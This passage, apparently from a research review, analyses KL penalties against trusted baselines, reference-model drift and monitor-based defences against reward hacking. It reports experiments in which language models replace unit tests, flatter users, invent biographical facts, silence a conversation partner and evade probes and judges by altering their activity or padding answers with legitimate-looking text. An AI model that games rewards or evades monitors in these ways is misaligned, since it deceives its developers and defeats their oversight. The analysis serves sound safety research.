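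Trust based on a model's limited capability doesn't depend on which situations were sampled. A model that can't write working malware won't do so in any situation, including ones nobody has tested. Pan and colleagues relied on something similar when they chose fairly small networks as Polynomaly's trusted policies. But limited capability offers no protection against harm that needs no skill, such as recommending the wrong dose of a drug. The assurance also doesn't carry over to a stronger model that stays close to the baseline. A weak model might occasionally type each command of a computer attack but never combine them, while a stronger model could combine them without making any one command much more common.

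People may also trust a baseline because it imitates somebody they trust. This is attractive because people often behave sensibly in unfamiliar situations, and a good imitator might do the same. Language models start out imitating human text, though nobody chose most of the writers for their trustworthiness.

### An imitator is not the person it imitates

Suppose a trusted operator never presses a certain button. Observing the operator can't establish this with certainty, so a model trained on those observations presses the button 1% of the time. It is still an excellent imitator by the usual measure, KL(operator ‖ imitator), which is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. If a new policy, trained to stay close to the imitator, presses the button 10% of the time, KL(policy ‖ imitator) is only 0.14 nats, but KL(policy ‖ operator) is infinite.

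Imitation learning heavily penalises a model for ruling out something the person does, but only slightly for allowing something the person never does. The KL penalty then keeps the new policy close to the imitator. Cohen and colleagues note that the divergence between the person and the imitator and the divergence between the imitator and the new policy can both be small while the divergence between the new policy and the person is infinite.

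The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator of a person. The imitator considers every program that could be producing the person's actions and gives a program of length L bits a starting weight of 2^−L, so simpler explanations count for more. It then reweights the programs by how well they predicted the actions so far, and uses the new weights to average their predictions of the next action. This method is called Solomonoff induction, and no computer can run it exactly.

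In the theorem, trusted people act first and a reinforcement learning agent then takes over. The agent maximises a utility function U, which scores whole histories from 0 to 1, under a limit on its total KL divergence from the imitator. Write K for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, and let E be an event that has never happened before. When E happens, then for any level v below the highest achievable utility, some policy achieves more than v at a divergence of at most

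ln 2 × ( d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) ) nats.

Here ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant for the code that searches for a good policy. This bound comes from the proof. The printed theorem divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying by it, which makes its bound about twice as loose.

The proof adds one instruction to each program in the imitator's collection. Once E has happened, the program must search for a policy that achieves more than v and follow it. The instruction adds Δ bits, where Δ is the sum in brackets. Until E happens, the new program makes the same predictions as the old one, so the person's behaviour doesn't change their relative weights, and the new program's weight stays at least 2^−Δ times the old one's. Across the whole collection, the imitator therefore gives a weight of at least 2^−Δ to the possibility that the person will now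 start maximising U. A policy that does so is at most 2^Δ times as likely as the imitator to produce any sequence of actions, so the natural logarithm of that ratio is at most Δ × ln 2.

If the extra instruction takes 300 bits, the penalty is 208 nats. The agent incurs it only once, however long it acts, so over a million actions it averages 0.0002 nats per action. The penalty also doesn't depend on how safely the trusted people behaved.

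More data hardly helps, because some simple events will still not have happened. Reaching a given number of steps for the first time is one such event, and it can be simple even when the number is very large, since some large numbers, such as a trillion, have short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The agent can imitate the baseline until such an event occurs and keep its whole KL budget for afterwards.

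The theorem shows that the policy exists within the budget, but training may not find it. The policy is dangerous only if the agent can find it and very high utility requires something harmful. Cohen and colleagues think this is plausible for a capable agent that could seize control of its own reward. They also argue against switching to total variation distance, which adds up differences in probability. Under a limit on that distance, the agent makes only the actions that maximise its utility more likely, even if the baseline is a perfect copy of the trusted person. The chi-squared divergence would be stricter than KL here, for the reason given earlier.

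### The silent teacher

No one can run the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral wrote a student's side of a conversation, and a trained agent wrote the teacher's. A small program rated how positive the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the baseline for the teacher.

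The researchers first tried a constant KL penalty, but couldn't find a weight that worked. Either the penalty stopped restraining the agent once it had found a high-scoring strategy, or the agent never learned anything. They then gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and each of its empty replies counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence too, so the agent could stay silent with almost no further use of the budget. It also learned to use single line spacing, which made room for more replies and more reward. With 10 nats, it could not silence the conversation completely, but it used most of its budget moving towards silence.

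GPT-3.5 rated the untrained Mixtral teacher's conversations above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation without raising the budget, the average divergence per token halved, but empty replies stayed about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A limit on the average divergence per token would therefore have made the agents look safer than they were.

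A policy that always does something the baseline does once in 22,000 times diverges from it by 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps silent after a student has said something like "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the agent was probably further from real teachers than from Mixtral. This is a guess, since nobody counted, and text from the web may well include broken transcripts with blank turns. The experiment also can't confirm that the policies with the highest reward tend to be simple, which the theorem needs, because silence is simple for other reasons. But the run does show an agent steering an imitator into an unwanted pattern that adds little divergence once it has started.

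### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which two of them had developed in earlier work. The pessimistic imitator keeps a set of models of the person that are still plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns.

Suppose there are two plausible models of the operator. One gives a probability of 0.7 to turning left, 0.3 to turning right and 0 to pressing the button. The other gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The pessimistic imitator takes the lower probability for each action, which gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0. These add up to 0.8, so with the remaining probability of 0.2 it asks a person what to do. The imitator itself never presses the button, because one plausible model gives that action a probability of 0.

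If the true model of the person is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. So for any policy π,

KL(π ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π ‖ person),

and a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is within 10 nats of the person. Anything the person would never do stays impossible. Things the person does very rarely can still become common, because 10 nats allows that even with a perfect baseline.

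The drawback is that the agent sometimes stops and waits for a human. Cohen and colleagues cite a result that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. The probability therefore falls towards zero, but it may fall slowly. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t is consistent with this result, and would mean about 200 requests in the first 10,000 steps and 2,000 in the first million.

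A setting called α determines how implausible a model must be before the imitator drops it. To be 99% sure of keeping the true model, designers must set α below a hundredth of that model's starting weight. This weight is tiny because describing a person takes a very long program. Such a small α keeps a great many models in the set, so they disagree more often and the agent has to ask more often.

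Nobody has a practical way to build this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might not include the right model. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a very capable system achieves.

Learned baselines can have the opposite fault and be too certain in unfamiliar situations. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots whose baselines were neural networks trained on expert demonstrations. For each situation, the network predicted an average action and a spread around it, which represented its uncertainty. The spread should have grown in situations the experts never reached, but it shrank almost to zero.

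The KL penalty then pulls the new policy hard towards a poor guess. If two normal distributions have the same standard deviation σ and their averages differ by 1, the KL divergence between them is 1/(2σ²), which is 0.5 nats for σ = 1 but 50 nats for σ = 0.1. Rudner and colleagues got much better results with a Gaussian process, a kind of model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data.

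In new situations, the baseline's probabilities come from how the imitator extrapolates, and nobody has checked them against what the trusted person would do. The ideal imitator allows too much in these situations, and these networks allowed too little.

### Where do trusted distributions come from?

Demski and Garrabrant object in *Embedded Agency* that quantilization takes the hardest part for granted. Someone has to supply the trusted distribution, estimate its average error c, and choose an acceptable risk r. The quantilizer then keeps the top fraction c/r, which is 1% when c = 0.001 and r = 0.1. If the true average error is ten times the estimate, the risk is also ten times the chosen level. Demski and Garrabrant also worry that developers will be tempted to keep raising r because performance seems to improve each time, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

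The best reply is that trusting a distribution is much easier than trusting every action in it. In an example from the same paper, a large heap of apples contains one rotten one. A random apple is very probably fine, even though we can't vouch for any particular apple. If the heap has 1,000 apples and we choose at random from the ten that look best, the chance of getting the rotten one is at most 10%. Developers can get a trusted distribution by recording what competent people ordinarily do, and they can estimate its average error by checking a random sample. The distribution also only has to be free of the particular harms they care about.

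This answers the objection for faults common enough to turn up in a sample. The objection still seems right about rare disasters, which matter most and for which c remains largely a guess. Developers also usually train against a learned imitation of people's behaviour rather than the behaviour itself, so the problem Cohen and colleagues describe comes back.

*Embedded Agency* also objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to remain one when it improves itself or builds another agent. Developers face a similar problem when they replace a model, because the checks on the old model don't carry over to the new one.

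### Why developers replace the reference

An old baseline can block real improvement. Suppose two images score equally well on the proxy, but the reference model produces one of them a thousand times less often than the other. The optimal policy under the KL penalty keeps that ratio, even if the rarer image fits the request better. He and colleagues therefore copy the current model into the reference whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after a maximum number of training steps.

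In a counting test, they trained an image generator on requests for one to nine objects and then asked it for ten or eleven, which the original model almost never produced correctly.

| Training | 1–9 objects | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 1% | 1% |
| Fixed reference, β = 0.04 | 41% | 9% | 7% |
| Fixed reference, β = 0.01 | 56% | 27% | 15% |
| No penalty | 77% | 28% | 15% |
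| GARDO, with an updated reference | 77% | 38% | 18% |

The heavier penalty held the model back. But the last row doesn't isolate the effect of updating the reference, because GARDO also limits the penalty to the images with the most doubtful scores and gives extra reward for variety.

There are also signs of drift. On the task of writing readable text in images, training GARDO for 1,400 steps instead of 600 raised the proxy from 0.92 to 0.96, but most of the other quality measures fell slightly. The score from one model of human preferences was 9.70 for the original model, 9.75 after 600 steps and 9.51 after 1,400. These changes are small, and 600 steps of ordinary training without a penalty lowered the same score further, to 8.11.

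Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested updates to the reference model more directly in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained four language models to summarise online posts and used a larger reward model as the true objective. Replacing the reference model, typically every 200 steps, raised the share of summaries that beat the reference summaries from 62% to 78% for one model, from 69% to 76% for another, and from 54% to 70% for a third. The fourth stayed at about 82%.

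By the earlier calculation, replacing the reference several times should have the same effect as a weaker penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tested this by comparing five rounds at β = 0.3 with ordinary training at β = 0.06. The proxy scores were similar, as predicted, but the true score was considerably higher when the reference was replaced. Lowering β in stages while keeping the original reference also helped, but less. Real training moves towards the best policy gradually, so the route it takes can affect the result.

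They explain the difference by the shape of the proxy around the trained policy. A slight change to the model's weights greatly lowers the score at a sharp peak but barely changes it at a flat one. They argue that hacks often depend on exact quirks and so tend to lie on sharp peaks. In one run, for example, the model learned to fool a judge with unnecessary brackets and formatting tags. When training continued for some time before each replacement, the policy settled into a flatter region, where the reward model became more accurate about the policy's answers.

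On a second task, general instruction following, the replacements did slightly better than a fixed reference for the smallest of three models and slightly worse for the other two, so the benefit is not reliable.

### Training without a baseline

If flatness is what helps, developers could aim for it directly with gradient regularisation, which needs no reference model. This method subtracts a penalty that grows with the steepness of the proxy, measured by the squared length of the proxy's gradient with respect to the model's weights. To estimate how the penalty changes each update, the method calculates the gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance along it, calculates the gradient again and compares the two.

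On the instruction task, gradient regularisation beat both kinds of KL penalty for all three model sizes. For the largest, it won 59% of comparisons, against 53% for the KL penalty with a fixed reference and 49% with a replaced one. In another test, where a small language model graded school maths answers, the trained model's accuracy went from 37.5% to 1.9% without regularisation, 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. This comparison may overstate the method's advantage, because Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune the strength of either penalty for the maths tasks, and they tried a second learning rate for gradient regularisation but apparently not for the KL penalty.

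They warn that a proxy could also have flat peaks in the wrong places, and that the method might then cause reward hacking. They hadn't seen this happen. But in the later experiment on trusted-direction projection, a model trained with gradient regularisation solved none of the maths problems once the loophole was gone. A loophole that works on every problem might well be a flat peak, though nobody has tested that explanation.

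Gradient regularisation also gives up the link to examined behaviour that a trusted baseline provides. A flat peak may be a sign that the proxy is accurate nearby, but nobody has examined the behaviour there, and no bound limits how far it can differ from behaviour that has been examined.

### How small steps add up

Each time developers replace the reference model, such a bound weakens a little. Suppose each new model may make any act at most ten times as likely as its predecessor did, and the original baseline does something disastrous one time in a million. The table gives the highest rate of disastrous acts each generation can reach, and how far that model would be from its predecessor and from the original if it changed as little else as possible.

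| Generation | Disaster rate | KL from previous model | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0014 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 | 0.14 | 1.06 |

After three generations the disaster can be a thousand times as common as it was originally, although every model passed the same test. An auditor also cannot find the total divergence by adding up the steps. The five divergences in the third column sum to 0.16 nats, while the fifth model is 1.06 nats from the original. With a limit of 0.15 nats, all five models would pass when compared with their predecessors, but the fifth would fail when compared with the original.

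These are upper limits, which a model will reach only if the proxy keeps rewarding the same disastrous act. Developers can interrupt the growth by correcting the proxy between generations. The arithmetic is the same whether a generation is a few hundred training steps or a public release.

The rule He and colleagues use to update the reference would be a strange choice for a safety check, because it replaces the reference when the model has moved far away from it, which is when an auditor would want to stop and investigate. The rule makes sense for its intended purpose of keeping the penalty from stalling training.

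Developers have good reasons to compare each new model with the previous one, which resembles it most closely and has the most recent record of use. An original from several years earlier might be so different from every new model that the distance would no longer be very informative. Developers who want to change baselines at each release and still keep three generations within a factor of ten overall could allow each generation a factor of only about 2.15, since 2.15³ is roughly 10.

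They could also check each new baseline from scratch instead of relying on its closeness to the last one. Examining 3,000 answers from the first generation in the table would give only a 3% chance of finding a disaster, but by the third generation the chance would be 95%. Fresh checks could therefore catch the drift before it went much further, provided the examiners recognised a disaster when they saw one.

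Keeping the original model takes few resources, and it may still be a good standard for the few outcomes that people trusted it to avoid. For example, an image generator that can't count to ten may still be a good guide to which pictures a model should never produce, though not to how many apples a picture should contain.

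## How do developers use the comparison, and what happens when a model is trained against it?

Technical reports and research papers from 2025 and 2026 describe comparisons with a baseline both during and after training, but many of the reasons they give for a KL penalty have little to do with reward hacking.

### Which recipes still penalise distance?

RLHF with a learned reward model still usually includes the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, gives the reason that the policy may otherwise exploit the reward model's errors.

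Some developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with automatic checks, such as maths problems with known answers. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two such recipes from 2025. Hu and colleagues trained a model to reason using rule-based rewards and no penalty. Yu and colleagues removed the penalty from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each answer against other answers to the same problem. They argued that a model can be allowed to diverge far from its starting point if this improves its reasoning. That is a good argument when the check is sound, but the tests in SimHack were also automatic, and small models still learned to exploit them.

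In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek keeps a KL penalty in the training formula but varies its strength by domain, because weakening or removing it can improve performance in areas such as maths. DeepSeek says this comes from practical experience and does not report the strengths it used.

One reason to keep the KL penalty is to stop a model from forgetting what it could already do. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without the penalty, the training objective makes no reference to the original model, so nothing in it discourages forgetting. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested how much the penalty helps. In one set of results, a model trained without it scored 4.1 in one domain and 74.0 in another. With the usual penalty, the scores were 34.4 and 61.1. But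 in another set, the usual penalty lowered both scores, from 56.0 to 23.6 and from 49.1 to 37.3.

In all three sets of results, reversing the KL divergence, so that it averages over the reference model's choices instead of the new model's, gave a better overall average than the usual penalty or no penalty.

The other common reason for using a KL penalty is to keep training stable. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without the penalty when rewards were rare and came only at the end of a task. That penalty measured distance from the recent copy of the model that had written the answers, so the result doesn't show that a trusted baseline is useful. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that a heavier penalty delayed the collapse of training but also lowered accuracy in maths, because it kept the model too close to where it started.

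The choice of formula also matters, because developers usually estimate the divergence from the tokens the model writes. Let r be a token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the new model. Both −ln r and r − 1 − ln r average to the usual KL divergence, but training that directly minimises the second follows, on average, the slope of the reversed divergence. It can also give huge weight to a single token. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the new model gives it 0.001, r is 100 and the push towards that token has a weight of 99. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a corrected version for this reason.

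*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that training was still stable when the second expression was used this way, but performance was worse than when the first was subtracted from the reward. Using the second expression in the reward caused training to collapse partially or completely at every strength tested.

The reversed divergence may preserve abilities well, but it is much worse at preventing new kinds of harm. If a new model does something disastrous 10% of the time and the reference model never does it, the reversed divergence between them can be only 0.105 nats. A developer who chooses this version to prevent forgetting may therefore lose much of the protection that the original penalty provided.

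*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses KL divergence to merge specialist models. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists, in areas such as maths and coding, and then replaced its final stage of reinforcement learning with distillation. A single student model writes answers, and training reduces its KL divergence from the specialist for that kind of task. The formula looks like the RLHF penalty, but it pulls the student towards a model that has just been through reinforcement learning. If the coding specialist has learned to exploit its tests, a student that matches it closely will learn to do the same. The developer Reflection also merged specialists by distillation, according to the *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026).

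### Failure rates are not distances

Both DeepSeek reports compare new models with earlier ones, using test scores. For V3.2, DeepSeek introduced a way of processing long texts that takes less computation, and tested whether the change had damaged the model's ability to use them. An experimental version scored four points higher than its predecessor, V3.1-Terminus, on one benchmark and did better on several measures of a second benchmark. DeepSeek concluded that the change had done no harm. Since the model passed, we can't tell what DeepSeek would have done if it had failed.

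The V4 report compares base models on 24 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, programming, maths and long texts. The larger V4 model beat V3.2 on most of them but scored lower on one programming benchmark (59.2, against 63.9 for V3.2). None of the 24 measures safety or reward hacking. Base models also haven't yet had the reinforcement learning that could teach them reward hacking, so this comparison couldn't have revealed it.

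Beam is Reflection's first open-weight model, so Reflection compared it with other developers' open models instead of a predecessor. Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Its testing before release also included a reward-hacking benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. All three reports present these comparisons as evidence of how good the new model is, and none presents them as a condition for release. The reports are therefore weak evidence that comparing a model with its predecessor changes what developers do.

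None of these figures measures the distance between two models. Suppose the old model fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts, and the new one fails on a different 20. Both have a failure rate of 2%, but comparing their answers prompt by prompt would reveal the change. Conversely, a model can remain very close to the baseline in KL divergence while a rare failure becomes a thousand times more common.

Unlike a distance, a failure rate can distinguish an improvement from a deterioration, because somebody has decided which answers count as failures. But it covers only the failures the test is designed to detect, and measuring a change requires many answers when those failures are rare. For an 80% chance of detecting that a failure rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, developers need about 2,300 answers from each model. If the rate doubles from 1 in 10,000, they need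 about 235,000 from each.

### When a detector enters the reward

A developer with a good detector may be tempted to subtract its suspicion score from the training reward, which makes the detector part of the proxy. Training can then raise the new reward either by removing the bad behaviour or by changing it until the detector no longer recognises it. Pan and colleagues warned about this problem in 2022.

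The KL penalty is one comparison score used in training. It is calculated from the two models' probabilities, so training can't fool it in the way it might fool a judge. But training can still produce harmful changes that add little to the penalty. If developers have already penalised a model for KL divergence, a small divergence at the end of training is mostly a result of the penalty and is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

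In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied detectors that read a model's answers or internal activity. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on three tasks with loopholes.

| Task | What earns reward | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | Passing tests | The model can replace the tests |
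| Patients' medical questions | Agreeing with a physician's answer | Agreeing with the patient's wrong guess earns half as much |
| Short biographies | Detail, accuracy and quality | Extra detail can outweigh invented facts |

The researchers ran each set-up ten times, always with a KL penalty. They called a detector used in training a monitor. Without one, the model learned to hack in all ten runs on the standard programming problems, despite the KL penalty. They tested two types of monitor: a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and a judge, which is a larger language model that reads the answer. When the researchers subtracted a penalty for each flagged answer, the model still learned to hack in most programming runs.

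The rewards help explain why. A successful hack earned 3.5 points. An honest attempt earned about 1.55 on average, since the model solved around 35% of the problems. Suppose the penalty is 3 points and the monitor is right 90% of the time. Then

hack: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8,

honest attempt: 1.55 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

The honest attempt has the higher expected reward, so training should favour it. But if the model finds a type of hack that the monitor catches less than 75% of the time, hacking will again have the higher expected reward. We can't determine from the monitor's average accuracy before training whether such a hack exists.

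To test this, Wong and colleagues made artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels, so the monitors' mistakes had no pattern for the model to exploit. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training.

When trained against the probes, the model first learned hacks that the probes already tended to miss. Later, its internal activity also changed, so that the same text received a lower suspicion score than before training. When the model was trained against the judge, its hacked answers increasingly contained text that made them look legitimate. The share of hacks with one such feature rose from 5% to 29%. Each feature correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes, so no single one explains much of the problem.

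Stronger penalties suppressed hacking better but encouraged more evasion. In the most extreme set-up, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only incorrect answers. With probes, leaving flagged answers out of training instead of penalising them prevented the change in internal activity, although the model could still learn hacks that the probe missed. With judges, leaving flagged answers out instead of penalising them made no difference.

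More capable judges held up better when the model was trained against them. The four judges tested had similar accuracy before training, but the model solved 19.4% of the test problems after training against GLM 5.1 and only 12.7% after training against Qwen3 235B. Easier training problems also reduced hacking. Without a monitor, the model learned to hack in 60% of runs on the easiest set and 100% of runs on the hardest. This fits SimHack's explanation that hacks spread more easily when honest solutions are rare.

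Wong and colleagues then used these lessons to improve the monitors for the other two tasks. In the biography task, they used a more capable judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier problems. Hacking fell by 86 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, whereas the original judge had not reduced it. In the medical task, both types of monitor reduced hacking to about the level of a model trained without the loophole.

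But the improved probe reduced hacking in the biography task by only 9 points. It caught 68% of the hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. The study also covers just one small model, which answered without writing out its reasoning. It tested only loopholes the researchers already understood. The study is good evidence that monitors can fail in these ways, but weaker evidence about how often they would fail in a large training run.

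### Training the detector against an opponent

Developers could respond by exposing the detector to evasion before using it. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) do this in two stages. In the first, they train a "Hacker" to get high scores from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection by an "Auditor". The Auditor learns to recognise the Hacker's exploits from the reward model's internal activity. In the second, they stop training the Auditor and use it to train a new model.

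Some of the Hacker's answers may be good, so Beigi and colleagues need a way to decide which are exploits. They compare each answer with a pair that people have already judged. For example, the preferred answer in the pair might score 2, the rejected one 1 and the Hacker's 4. The Hacker's answer then beats the preferred one by twice the gap between the pair, which makes it suspicious. It is more suspicious if it also differs from the rejected answer in an unusual direction within the reward model's internal activity.

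In the second stage, the training reward for an answer is

R × A^γ,

where R is the reward model's score, A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and γ sets the severity. The Auditor gave genuine answers an average of 0.89 and exploits an average of 0.21. With γ = 2, those values would leave 79% of the score for a genuine answer but only 4% for an exploit. The formula makes sense only for positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.

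The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first three rows measure unwanted behaviour, so lower is better. The last two measure usefulness.

| Measure | Before RLHF | RLHF, no KL penalty | RLHF with KL penalty | Retrained reward model | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Answer length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheating on programming tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
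| Helpfulness | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Programming problems solved | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The KL penalty reduced every form of hacking, but it also reduced the improvement in usefulness. The Auditor reduced hacking further and kept nearly all of the improvement. Even so, the final model cheated on programming tests almost five times as often as it had before RLHF.

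The "retrained reward model" learned from the Hacker's answers, so comparing the last two columns helps separate the value of those answers from the value of the Auditor. The Auditor may do better because it can use information in the reward model's internal activity that the final score leaves out. This is more likely than the explanation Beigi and colleagues give, which is that a retrained reward model is a single repair that training can eventually get around, while the Auditor checks every answer. The retrained reward model also scores every answer, and the Auditor is just as fixed during the second stage.

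The Auditor also has an advantage over the probes in Wong and colleagues' study. Those probes read the internal activity of the model being trained, which training can change. The Auditor reads the activity of a separate, fixed reward model, so the new model can influence it only through the text of its answers. The new model may still find text that the Auditor wrongly accepts. Beigi and colleagues expect ordinary training to search for such text less intensively than the Hacker did, but a longer run or a more capable model might search harder.

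An Auditor trained on one kind of hack may not recognise other kinds either. Auditors trained on flattery recognised excessive length fairly well, and vice versa, with AUROCs of 75% to 77%. Transfer to or from cheating on programming tests was much worse, at 55% to 62%. Hacking also spread between tasks. A Hacker trained only to cheat on programming tests flattered users 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2%.

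### Should developers train on a check or hold it back?

Training on a check may produce a better model, but it makes the check less informative. Suppose half of all training runs produce a good model, and a check passes 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

odds of a good model after a pass = odds before × P(pass | good) / P(pass | bad).

The odds that a model is good are 1 to 1 before the check. Passing multiplies them by 9, so a model that passes is good 90% of the time.

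Now suppose the developer adds the check to the training reward, and afterwards every model passes, whether good or bad. Passing then doesn't change the odds that a model is good. If training on the check raised the share of good models from 50% to 80%, the developer would have done better to keep it out of training, because the chance of releasing a good model falls from 90% to 80%. If training raised the share to 95%, the developer is better off, even though the check can no longer distinguish good models from bad ones. Training on the check is worthwhile here only if it multiplies the odds of a good model by at least nine.

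That comparison assumes the developer can discard models that fail the check, and holding a check back has little value if nobody will act on a failure. With the held-back check, half of all runs fail, so getting one that passes takes two runs on average. If a developer can do only one run and will release the model whatever the result, training on the check raises the chance of a good model from 50% to 80%.

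A second training run may not give the developer a new chance at a good model, because runs that use nearly the same data and methods will probably share the same faults. Suppose a training recipe produces either only good models or only bad ones, with equal probability, and the developer repeats it until a model passes. Suppose also that good models pass 90% of the time and bad ones 10%. If the first model passes, it has a 90% chance of being good. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is 50%. If the first two fail and the third passes, it is only 10%. After a failure, the developer should therefore change the recipe instead of repeating it.

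One compromise is to train on one check and hold back another, but this works only if they have different weaknesses. Wong and colleagues tested this using answers from three of the runs trained against the Qwen judge. That judge's accuracy had fallen by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in the training had fallen by 30% to 34%. These estimates are uncertain, and better judges or instructions might have prevented the drop, but a second language model with the same instructions is not an independent check.

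DeepSeek-V4 has even less separation between the model and its judge. For tasks that are hard to check automatically, the same network writes answers and grades them, and training improves both abilities together. DeepSeek reports that this gives robust scores with a small number of human labels. But if the network has learned a wrong standard for good answers, the same error could affect both its answers and its grades, so the grades would be a poor substitute for an outside check.

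A more promising combination would be to train against a judge and hold back a comparison with a trusted baseline, such as model diffing, as a separate check. In the backdoor tests, training that suppressed telltale words greatly weakened Diff Mining but not the comparison of weights, so at least some methods fail in different ways. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Beigi and colleagues tried this combination, so it would need its own test.

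Training on a check is most likely to work when the check's mistakes are hard to exploit and the model can often earn the reward honestly. The improved judge in the biography task and the Auditor are the best evidence here that it can work. But the researchers could confirm this only by also measuring the results in ways not used in training. Wong and colleagues could identify hacks directly because they had chosen the loopholes, and Beigi and colleagues used separate tests of flattery and programming. If developers train on every check they have, they can't tell from high scores whether the model has improved or has learned to evade the checks.
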